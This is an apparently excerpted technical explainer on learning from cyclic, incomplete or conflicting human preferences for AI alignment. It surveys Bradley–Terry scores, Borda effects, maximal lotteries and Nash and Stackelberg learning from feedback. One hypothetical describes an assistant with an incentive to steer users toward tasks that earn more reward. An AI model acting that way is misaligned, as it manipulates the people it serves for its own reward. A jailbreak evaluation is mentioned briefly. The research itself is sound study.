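| E | −0.5 | −1 |

Adding gives A and B the same score, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. The scores are equal because B also appears in comparisons with D and E. If the person also preferred B to another output, F, B would score higher than A. Adding also counts some information twice. "A over B" and "B over C" alone put A one point above C. Including "A over C", which already follows from them, increases the gap to two points.

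The revised rule treats each weight w as a target for the gap between two scores. It chooses the scores that minimise

Σ w · (w − (U(preferred) − U(other)))².

A now ranks above B, and comparing B with more outputs that it beats doesn't change either score. The rule gives three outputs the same score when the preferences among them are equally strong and form a cycle.

Armstrong had reached the same result for cycles more directly in *Toy model piece #1*, using a model he later marked as obsolete. The model merges everything in a cycle into a single point. If someone thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, the model treats them all as equally nice. A tie avoids choosing which answer to reject, but it is still a correction, because the person never said that the cities were equal.

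A commenter found another weakness in that model. Suppose D is the best of four outputs in one partial preference, and Z is the best of three in another. The model ranks D above Z, but if we replace the worst output in Z's group with three almost identical versions of it, Z moves above D. Armstrong answered that preferences between near-copies should count as a separate partial preference with very little weight, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a near-copy.

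In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and afterward thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them. Extending the preferences to new cases may be harder than combining them. One critic said that he values happy conscious experiences but does not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this.

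### Preferences that form during the questioning

All three kinds of correction assume that the overseer's answers reveal something that was there before anyone asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that this is often doubtful. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

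On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the first bet but asked for more money to sell the second. One common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount one could win. Developers who collect both comparisons and willingness to pay could see the same reversal in their data.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this research in arguing that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In their account, a person evaluates the options in several respects, tries to weigh those respects against each other, and then decides. The weighing can fail. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find no common measure for the two.

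If questioning helps form an overseer's preference, it may also shape how they revise it. An overseer who sees their prices first might change their choice to match, while one who sees their choice first might change the prices. Both would then be consistent but have opposite rankings. Armstrong warned that a question can create a preference where none existed, and that a questioner with a stake in the result could steer the answers. He therefore wanted to rely on short questions that leave people close to their normal state of mind. Showing an overseer their contradictions and asking them to think again is a much bigger intervention than asking a short question.

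A preference formed this way can still be worth using. The mathematician may never have considered what makes a proof valuable until someone asked her to choose between two, and her answer after an hour's thought may be better than any she could have given before. As with debates, developers could vary the order in which they present a conflict and see whether the revised rankings change.

### Standards for the role instead of preferences

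Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what the overseer judges. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow job would have criteria for that job, and a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They favor this partly because a person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts. People want different things as parents and as employees, and a single utility function for both roles would remove differences they may have good reason to keep.

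They also see a danger in applying one score across contexts. Suppose an assistant typically earns a reward of 9 for writing summaries and 6 for tax research, and training gives it the goal of increasing its total reward over time. It then has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for summaries. Each reward might measure performance on its own task well, but the problem comes from treating the rewards as amounts of the same thing.

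Overseers who apply a standard still have to rank outputs. If the standard for code review covers security, readability and speed, and one change is more secure while another is more readable, someone has to decide which meets the standard better. An overseer who counts the criteria on which each change wins can produce a cycle just as easily as with personal preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually make such trade-offs within a single context well enough for a utility function to represent them.

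A shared standard changes the basis for correcting an overseer's judgments. If an overseer is reporting personal preferences, nobody else has much authority to say which of three conflicting answers is wrong. But colleagues can point to the wording of a shared standard, and the people who agreed on it can add a rule. For example, they could decide that security comes first, that readability matters only between equally secure changes, and that speed breaks any remaining ties. Judgments that follow this rule can't form a cycle, though the overseer's own preferences may be as cyclic as before.

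## Several utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent the preferences of the mathematician who cannot choose between a strong but unreadable proof and a clear but weaker one. Developers can leave the two proofs unranked by scoring each output with several utility functions instead of one. They can also use several utility functions to represent a group of overseers who disagree.

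### One overseer who cannot rank some pairs

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that a weaker kind of utility function still exists. If the overseer prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher average utility. But lotteries the overseer cannot compare can also have different average utilities, so the function does not show which preferences the overseer has.

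Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. They assumed transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Under these assumptions, there is a set of functions such that the overseer considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an average utility. If L has the higher average under some functions and M has the higher average under others, the overseer cannot rank them.

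Suppose an overseer cares about a program's speed and safety but has no view on how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety.

| Version | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 7 |

The overseer prefers B to D because B is better on both speed and safety. They cannot rank A, B and C against one another. But a system that produces A and B half the time each averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety, so if the scores are cardinal, the overseer prefers it to a system that always produces C.

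Slightly improving A confirms that A and B are not tied. If we raise A's speed from 8 to 9, B is still safer, so the overseer still cannot choose. This test works only if the overseer notices the improvement.

An overseer may also know the trade-off only partly. If they judge that a point of safety is worth at least 1.5 points of speed, B is better than A, because its 6 extra points of safety are worth at least 9 points of speed and B is only 6 points lower on speed. If they can only say that a point of safety is worth between half a point and 3 points of speed, A and B remain unranked.

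### How many functions it takes

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, study overseers who compare records of whole tasks and leave some pairs unranked. Suppose an overseer prefers W to X and Y to Z, but cannot rank any other pair. Two utility functions together represent these preferences exactly.

| Output | Function 1 | Function 2 |
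|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 2 |

Drago and colleagues build such functions by sorting the outputs into lists that the overseer can rank from top to bottom. In this example, one list is W then X, and the other is Y then Z. Each list gets its own function, which places the outputs on that list as high as the preferences allow. This method is fast but can use far more functions than necessary. If the overseer cannot rank any two of ten reports, it produces ten functions, although two would be enough, one ranking the reports from 1 to 10 and the other from 10 to 1.

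Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even checking whether three functions are enough is NP-hard. Developers can use a few more functions than necessary, but each extra one may need its own reward model.

These functions are only ordinal, but comparing systems that draw their outputs at random requires averages. Drago and colleagues therefore say that one system dominates another only if its average is at least as high for every choice of numbers that fits the preferences. With a complete ranking, this is easy to check by testing whether, for every n, the first system is at least as likely as the second to produce one of the n best outputs. The reckless system, which produces the best of three code changes 70% of the time and the worst otherwise, is more likely than the steady one to produce the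 best change but less likely to produce one of the best two, so neither dominates.

When some pairs are unranked, the direct check goes through every complete ranking that agrees with the overseer's preferences. Ten reports with no ranked pairs have 3,628,800 such rankings. Drago and colleagues have no fast method and suspect the problem is inherently hard. They also assume developers already know the overseer's preferences, and leave open how to learn them from noisy answers.

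### Three consistent overseers can form a cycle

A group can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's are complete and transitive. Suppose three overseers rank three reports as follows.

| Overseer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Overseers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, overseers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and overseers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

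A score fitted to all nine comparisons gives the reports a three-way tie. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that random variation in training would probably give one of the options a slightly higher reward, and the system would then favour it for no good reason. Keeping three utility functions avoids the cycle and correctly records that the overseers agree on none of the comparisons, but it does not determine which report to produce.

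### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one score to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry score fitted this way ranks outputs by Borda count, the average rate at which an output wins against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can fit any set of scores.

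The result follows from the slope of the loss for each pair, nσ(d) − w, with w wins in n judgments and a score gap of d. Raising one output's score changes the gap in all of its pairs, so at the best fit these slopes must add up to zero. For each output i, this gives

Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ P(i over j),

where both sums run over the other outputs j. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each output's average win rate, even if they get every individual pair wrong. Outputs with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores and the Borda counts put the outputs in the same order.

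Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. But red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest score.

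| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

Without green, blue would win. Including green therefore changes which colour comes first, even though all five people prefer red to green. Developers could change the top output in the same way, by choosing which other outputs to include.

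Members of the group can also manipulate the result. If the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, blue still wins 6 comparisons, but red drops to 4 and green rises to 5, so blue gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooled training can give people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Red may still be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Suppose each person gives their favourite 10 points and the two people who rank blue last give it 0. If the other three, who rank blue first, give red 9 points, red averages 9.4 and blue averages 6. If they give red only 1 point, red averages 4.6 and blue still averages 6. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which colour has the higher average.

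Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but pooled comparisons favour leaving it out. The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking in some cases, for instance when the differences between people act like independent noise with the same distribution for every output.

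### Reward models with more than one score

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts an average and a spread for each output, using the same formula as the unequal-noise models that fitted AI judges' choices. In another, the model predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

They tested both on data in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's training data did not show which criterion each person had used. In the version with averages and spreads, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness. With the mixed data, this fell to 53%, which showed that information was missing from the data.

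A wide spread in an output's scores shows that people disagree about it, but not which people like it. Suppose two reports each score 10 with half of the readers and 0 with the other half. Each report's spread is the same whether the same half likes both reports or each half likes a different one. In the first case, the other half gets nothing useful from either report. In the second, letting readers choose between them would satisfy everyone.

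A mixture reward model keeps this information by using several complete scoring functions, each with a weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a mixture in which the total weight of the functions that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. In the colour example, a function with a weight of 60% ranks blue first, then red, then green, and a function with a weight of 40% ranks red first, then green, then blue. Together they reproduce all three observed percentages exactly.

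Finding a perfect match is NP-hard in general, even for a single prompt, but a small set of functions can come close. If developers could pick 25 people at random and use their own functions, the typical error in the predicted shares would be at most about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove functions that differ sharply from most people's views without losing much accuracy.

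They suggest training a separate system on each function. Users could then see answers from all of the systems, choose the system that suits them, or get an answer from a system drawn at random according to the functions' weights.

### What pairwise answers leave out

A mixture of utility functions that matches all the overseers' comparisons may still misrepresent their preferences. Suppose half of the overseers rank three reports A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But the best compromise differs, because everyone's second choice is B in the first case and A in the second. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases if the data don't record who made each one.

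Developers can distinguish them by recording which answers came from the same person, because everyone in the first group who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while nobody in the second group has both preferences. Full rankings also contain this information, and Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate even how much the strength of a preference varies between types of user.

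Even for a single pair, a 50–50 split can have several explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how two further questions can distinguish between them. The table assumes that people who cannot rank a pair choose either option with equal probability when forced to choose.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People decline to choose, if allowed |
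|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody can rank the pair | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers can detect lasting disagreement by asking the same person twice, and missing preferences by letting people decline to answer. They need both methods to tell these two explanations apart from each other and from random answers. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random answers look like lasting disagreement.

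### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of learning from comparisons alone. They define a method's distortion as

best possible average utility / average utility the method achieves,

in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half of the best possible average. Each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β again measures how reliably they choose the better option.

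If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. When nothing else limits the system, the distortion of a fitted Bradley–Terry score is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for a fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
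| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable users make the problem worse. If users almost always choose the better output, their answers do not show how much better it is, so a spelling error can look as important as dangerous medical advice.

For example, let β be 5 and suppose that a fifth of users value output A at 1 and every other output at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other output at 0.1. Every output, including A, wins about 50% of its comparisons, so the data can't distinguish A from the rest. But A has an average utility of 0.2, while each other output averages 0.08. With many outputs, any method will probably miss A and get only 40% of the best possible average.

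Developers usually limit how far training can move the system from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of a fitted score can then grow exponentially with β. The fit may sacrifice accuracy on rarely compared pairs, and the limit can leave the system choosing mainly between the two outputs in such a pair. If developers choose the pairs in certain correlated ways, the distortion has no upper bound. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise preferences without fitting a score, achieves the best possible guarantee both with and without the limit on training.

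These are worst cases, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured milder losses in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees and training on one simulated comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method, which can give different groups different outputs, reduced this to 1.08. It extends the best guarantee to every group at once, including overlapping groups, but developers have to specify the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

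Serving groups separately can beat the best single policy. If half of users value only A and the other half only B, any single policy gets an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favourite gets 1. This does not help when everyone has to share the output, as with a code change to a common program.

### Acting on several utility functions

A system with several utility functions still has to choose something. Suppose an overseer is considering these changes to a program.

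| Option | Speed | Safety | Lower score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current version | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Small fix | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Partial rewrite | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Full rewrite | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If the system makes only unanimous improvements, it chooses the small fix, the only change that does not reduce speed or safety. This rule needs no common scale and never overrides an overseer's clear preference. But a tiny loss on one function can block a huge gain on another, and this problem gets worse with more functions. If ten overseers each had an independent 50% chance of favouring a change, all ten would favour it about one time in a thousand. The result also depends heavily on the current version, which stays in place whenever the overseers disagree.

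The worst-case rule chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, which here is the partial rewrite. This protects against very bad results on any one function. However, the functions must share a scale, and if one function always gives the lowest scores, it alone determines the choice. The rule would also reject a report that thousands of readers need if one reader strongly dislikes it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule, which judges each response by nearly its worst case, on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The rule scored each response by the utility level that it would fall below only 1% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response to the safe one in 25.1% of cases, and the cautious rule did so in 13.4%. On harmless prompts, the ordinary model picked the more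 helpful response 68.2% of the time and the cautious rule 66.2%. The cautious rule lost little accuracy in this test, which scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot.

A weighted average always gives a complete ranking, and developers can train on it directly. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this approach in 1955. If a group's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and respect unanimous preferences, a weighted sum of the members' utility functions can represent them. But the result depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. In the example, the full rewrite is best with equal weights, the partial rewrite is best once safety has more than 60% of the weight, and the small fix is best once safety has more than two-thirds. Averaging also brings back a single utility function, so it ranks pairs that the overseer could not rank and can let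 a majority outvote a minority every time.

The system can avoid choosing weights arbitrarily by asking the overseer. In this example, the overseer only needs to say how many points of speed a point of safety is worth. The full rewrite is best if the answer is below 1.5, the partial rewrite if it is between 1.5 and 2, and the small fix if it is above 2. The system can save the overseer's time by asking only when the answer could change its choice.

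With many overseers, Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking further questions when many people decline to choose, personalising outputs when disagreement persists, and treating the remaining disagreement as noise. Their simulations used 512 ordinary answers per pair, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of answers and 64 answers with the option to decline. Collecting that many answers would take a lot of overseers' time if each report took an hour to read. Some overseers may also have no answer even after careful thought, in which case the system has to wait or use one of the other rules.

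## Using pairwise preferences without a score

If an overseer's preferences form a cycle, no utility function can represent them, but the overseer can still say which of any two outputs is better. Developers can train a system on these comparisons without first giving each output a score.

### Two agents that try to beat each other

Christiano suggested having the overseer supply a number C(a, a′) comparing any two actions. It is positive if a is better than a′ and negative if it is worse, and its size shows how big the difference is. C must be antisymmetric, which means that swapping the actions reverses only the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). When two agents each propose an action, the one that proposes a gets a reward of C(a, a′) and the other gets C(a′, a), so their rewards always sum to zero.

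At an equilibrium of this game, neither agent can raise its average reward by changing only its own proposals. So neither proposes anything clearly worse than an option it could have found, because switching to that option would raise its reward. Christiano thought this gave sensible guarantees even when the overseer's preferences are not fully consistent.

The guarantee covers only options that the agents can find. If a four-page report would beat every long one but neither agent ever tries writing four pages, the game can settle on long reports.

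The overseer may also want to see the short-term consequences of both actions before comparing them. This is easy with two reports, but a company can move its customers to only one of two new database systems. The overseer then has to guess what would have happened with the other system, which adds noise to the comparison.

### Solving the game for a cycle

Most later work uses a pairwise preference function, P(y over y′), which gives the chance that the overseer prefers output y to output y′. Subtracting one half makes the function antisymmetric. Each agent assigns a probability to every output, and its reward is the average chance that the overseer prefers its output to an opponent's.

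The overseer in the earlier example prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. An agent that always produces A will lose 60% of the time to one that always produces C, so the equilibrium must be a mixture. With three outputs in a cycle, each output's share is proportional to the margin above 50% in the comparison between the other two. These margins are 20 points for B over C, 10 for C over A and 20 for A over B, so the agents choose A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%.

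| Opponent's report | How often the mixture wins |
|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 50% |
| B | 0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 50% |
| C | 0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 50% |

No report beats the mixture more than half the time. Neither does any other mixture, because its win rate against this one is an average of the win rates of the reports it contains. A system trained hard to maximize Bradley–Terry scores would instead always produce A.

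### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. The mathematician Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied it in the 1980s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose it as a target for training language models.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with five people and three colours, the lottery, unlike the pooled score, chooses blue whether or not green is an option.

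Adding a copy of an output doesn't change the other outputs' chances under the maximal lottery either. Suppose the overseer also compares an exact copy of report C. Because B does well against C and A does badly, B's average win rate rises from 50% to 57% and A's falls from 55% to 50%. The fitted scores would now put B first. The maximal lottery still gives A 40% and B 20%, and the two copies of C share the remaining 40%. This matters for training because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

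However, a small change in the preferences, or a small error in estimating them, can greatly change the lottery's probabilities. If C beat A only 51% of the time, the lottery would choose A and C about 49% of the time each. If C beat A 49% of the time, A would be the Condorcet winner and the lottery would always choose it.

### A utility function for pairs

In 1982 Fishburn published a theory of utility that allows cycles. It replaces the utility of one output with a function φ(x, y) of two, where φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). The overseer prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

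Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0,

with the sum running over every pair of outputs. Fishburn called this skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity axiom and weakens independence. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), it reduces to their ordinary utility function.

With a finite set of outputs, some lottery over them is always at least as good as every other lottery, even if the overseer's preferences form a cycle. This lottery is the equilibrium of the game with φ as the reward, so Christiano's comparison C can be used as φ.

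Unlike a win rate, φ can reflect how strongly the overseer prefers one output to another. Suppose an overseer would pay $1 to get A instead of B, $1 to get B instead of C and $4 to get C instead of A. With these amounts as φ, the best lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. B gets the largest probability because it can lose by at most $1, while A can lose by $4.

### Nash learning from human feedback

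Enumerating every possible report is impossible, so developers have to find the equilibrium by training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first train a preference model, a language model that reads two outputs together and predicts which one people prefer. They then look for the system π that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′).

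A reward model's scores depend on which outputs the training data contains, as the copy of report C showed, but the chance that people prefer A to B does not depend on how often C appears. With limited data, a preference model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

A system simply trained against itself may never settle. As A becomes more common, C becomes the better reply, then B, then A again. Averaging all the past versions would give the equilibrium, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues therefore designed Nash-MD so that the latest version of the model converges without averaging. Each update has two steps.

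1. Blend the current system π with the starting system μ: q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Make outputs that beat the blend more likely: new π(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(η · P(y over q)).

η is the step size, τ sets how strongly the method pulls the system back to its starting point, and ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add to 1. Suppose both systems begin by choosing A, B and C equally often. Against this mixture, A wins 53.3% of the time, B 50% and C 46.7%. With a step size of 1, the update raises A's chance to 34.5% and lowers C's to 32.2%. As A's share grows, C becomes more attractive again, while the blending damps the swings.

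If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This equilibrium includes the pull towards the starting system, so it only approximates the 40/20/40 mixture. A weaker pull (smaller τ) brings it closer to the mixture but slows the guaranteed convergence. The proof also assumes that developers can adjust each output's probability separately, which they can't do with a language model.

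Munos and colleagues tested an approximate version of Nash-MD on language models that summarized online posts. A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the summaries and chose those from the best Nash-MD system over those from a system trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. The rate was 48.9% when the system trained only against its current version and 14.8% when it trained only against the starting system, so blending the two helped.

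These results don't show that Nash learning is better than using a reward model. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully, and the preference model and reward model may have differed in quality. They present the experiment as an example of how to implement the method.

### A vector for each output

A preference model that processes two outputs together must run 4,950 times to compare every pair among 100 reports, and its answer can change if the two reports swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with the General Preference Model, which processes each output once and represents it as a vector, or list of numbers.

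With two numbers per output, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are

s(y, y′) = y₁y′₂ − y₂y′₁.

Swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the result. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.85) for B and (−1, −0.41) for C reproduce the cycle. For A over B, the formula gives 1 × 0.85 − 0 × 0 = 0.85, or a 70% chance of preferring A. It gives 0.85 for B over C (70%) and 0.41 for C over A (60%).

If the second number is 1 for every output, the formula becomes y₁ − y′₁, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model. With longer vectors, the model adds up several terms of the formula's general form, and if the vectors are long enough, it can represent any set of pairwise preferences among a finite set of outputs. It still needs only 100 readings for 100 reports, but reading them separately may lose some of the advantage of comparing them side by side.

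Zhang and colleagues first tested the General Preference Model on artificial cycles, which they built from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly. Bradley–Terry models predicted 50–63%, and no score can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. The test confirms that vectors can represent cycles, but because the cycles were artificial, it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them.

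They also used RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. In each case, the higher figure is the best result from four vector lengths. Each RewardBench prompt has only two answers to compare, and two answers can't form a cycle, so the gains may come from the model's extra flexibility.

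Zhang and colleagues used the vectors to train a language model and compared the results with training on Bradley–Terry scores. In all four comparisons, after three rounds, the systems trained with the vectors had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lower win rates after adjusting for length. Their answers were also longer, averaging 3,249 tokens in one case, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version.

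### Separating the score from the cycle

With two numbers per output, the General Preference Model can't represent an output that beats every member of a cycle. Each output is an arrow on a plane, and an arrow beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. If one arrow beats all the others, they must all lie within that half-turn. Each of them then beats only the ones further counterclockwise, so they can't form a cycle.

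Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors can represent some cases of this kind, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which no such dominant output fits. Their solution adds an ordinary score:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic part.

The cyclic part is computed from vectors and is bounded, so an output with a high enough score can beat every output in the cycle. This resembles how HodgeRank splits comparisons into a score part and a cyclic part, except that here a neural network learns both parts and can apply them to new outputs.

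On RewardBench 2, where the task in most categories is to pick the best of four answers, the combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model, against 56.4% for the best alternative. With a larger one it scored 70.95%, against 70.1% for Bradley–Terry. Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. With the larger model, removing parts of the design changed the average score by up to about a point, and sometimes raised it. Huang and colleagues highlight a gain from 73.53% to 74.51% on questions with several equally good answers, but these percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the gain would be a single question.

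The split is also imperfect. The vectors should average to zero if the cyclic part contains no overall ranking, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51).

Huang and colleagues then trained language models using mostly the score at first and gradually more of the cyclic part. A model trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for a model trained using the General Preference Model and 40.9% for one trained using Bradley–Terry scores. Even in the third and last round, their formula gave the score nearly four times the weight of the cyclic part. The result therefore supports combining the two parts, but gives little evidence of how much the cyclic part contributed.

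### A leader and a follower

In Nash learning, the two agents choose their outputs without seeing each other's. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) instead has a leader produce an output and a follower read it and try to produce something better. The leader learns to choose outputs that are hard to improve on.

In the cycle, A loses to C 60% of the time, while B and C each lose 70% of the time to the report that beats them. The leader therefore always produces A and doesn't need to randomize. The follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. Asking for an improvement three times brings the user back to A, much like the overseer in the money pump.

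This can still be useful if different users have different favourites. Suppose three rankings are equally common: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two random draws from the equal mixture of A, B and C include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The leader and follower never repeat a report, so they include the favourite 67% of the time after two reports and 100% after three. A lottery without repeats would do just as well.

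Pásztor and colleagues trained small language models using a preference model fitted to human judgments, and compared the results using a preference model. The leader performed about as well as a system trained with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons against it. The follower's answers beat the Nash-MD system's 59.4% of the time and the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower could also improve other systems' answers. Asking the Nash-MD system to improve its own answers did not help, so the follower's training seems to matter.

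With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers, and the leader had 35.0%. But the follower did worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. It scored 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader.

### Whether cycles are inevitable

Pairwise methods are most useful if cycles are common. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that under certain assumptions cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows. With at least three overseers and n outputs, the chance that their majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

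1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

In the simplest version, each overseer has a consistent ranking, and every possible ranking is equally likely. Three overseers can rank three outputs in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or one in 18. If we divide 300 outputs into 100 groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Cycles can also form among outputs from different groups, so the chance of having no cycles among all 300 outputs is even lower.

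If all rankings are equally likely, overseers are as likely to prefer gibberish to a correct proof as the reverse. Liu and colleagues therefore also prove the result for a model in which each output has a weight λ, and overseers tend to rank outputs with higher weights first. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many outputs there are. If the limits are 1 and 10, an overseer prefers the best output to the worst at most 91% of the time. As the number of outputs grows, many of them also have nearly equal weights, which makes cycles easier to form.

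In this second model, the chance that a randomly chosen overseer prefers output i to output j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores therefore describe the preferences of the whole population exactly, and those preferences contain no cycles. The cycles appear because a small group of overseers is a noisy sample of that population. For any fixed set of outputs with different weights, adding enough overseers would almost certainly remove the cycles. The theorem is a serious problem for scores if those few overseers are the only people whose preferences matter, but not if they represent a much larger public.

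The theorem also concerns only whether at least one cycle exists. Three mediocre reports in a cycle do little harm if a fourth beats them all, as in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. The theorem assumes that each overseer's ranking is consistent, so it does not estimate how often one person's preferences form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. They prove that, if there are no ties and the method does not pull the solution towards the starting system, the solution is a single output exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, an output that a majority prefers to each of the others. Under their assumptions, such winners become rare as the number of outputs grows.

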